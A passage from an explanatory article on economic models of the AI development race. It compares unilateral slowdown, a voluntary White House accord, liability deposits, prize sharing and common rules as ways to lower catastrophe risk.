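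In Gan's model, one laboratory can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring if everyone followed it. UChicago Harris is more optimistic, reporting that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they speed up if the prize is small enough.

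If every laboratory published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This would require much more disclosure than releasing open-weight models, because a developer can keep its methods secret and release a model months after finishing it. Immediate publication would also give the findings to foreign competitors, which Gan's model does not include.

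### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check that they work, appoint an outside auditor, and form an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

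In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could reduce the risk if they led laboratories to do more safety work. If all three laboratories used 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The drop would be larger if the laboratories didn't respond by also putting more into capability research. If they kept safety at 25% and followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

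Gan's finding that the accord doesn't slow the race follows largely from the model's setup, in which an audit can't delay a laboratory. An auditor that could hold back a release until the laboratory fixed a problem would slow that laboratory down, but the accord as Gan describes it doesn't give auditors that power.

### Liability, prize sharing and common rules

Tan doubts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race by itself. It might convince people that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the winner and loser would both suffer that catastrophe. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. OpenAI stopped training twice after its incidents in 2026 and soon resumed, although those incidents were far milder than the kind of disaster Tan has in mind.

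Liability lowers the payoff of winning because only the winner pays it. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the example where AGI is worth 100 and costs 10 to deploy, a 40% chance of having to pay a liability of 125 makes winning as bad as losing. With any larger liability, neither developer has a reason to rush. If the developer were certain to lose the deposit, a deposit of 50 would be enough.

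The liability has to be 400, twice one developer's loss from the catastrophe, to make each developer take both sides' losses into account. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the losses from a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help, and full ones might be possible for lesser disasters such as the failure of a power grid. Certification also requires auditors who can tell whether an AGI is safe. A government that expected AGI to bring it world domination would probably give up the deposit.

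Prize sharing would also work in this example, since neither developer has a reason to rush if the winner hands over more than 42% of the prize. Bova and colleagues find that a windfall clause can often benefit every firm if the firms agree to it before any of them has a clear lead. But sharing money does little for a state that fears losing military power, so it probably suits companies better than governments.

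A common rule could limit speed directly, without anyone having to put a price on a catastrophe. However, each developer would gain by secretly breaking it. Tan thinks monitoring would calm a race while AGI was still far off, but near the end, a developer that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out its own unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing. A rule that companies agreed among themselves could also break competition law. Gan thinks regulators should treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

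Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If they meant it, they see the race as a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma each would want to continue while everyone else paused. But a leader who planned to keep racing could say the same, since supporting a pause on that condition doesn't commit them to anything unless every competitor pauses.

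Company leaders can also have selfish reasons to want a rule. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A rule that slowed everyone equally would also preserve the companies' order, which suits those in front. Meta has been behind, and Mark Zuckerberg's August essay called for faster American innovation.

A company that wanted to slow down first would need its rivals to notice quickly and to believe that it would stay slow. At present, they can't see much of what it does. Even publishing its chip count wouldn't show them that it had slowed down, because it could use the same chips to serve customers or to train its next model.
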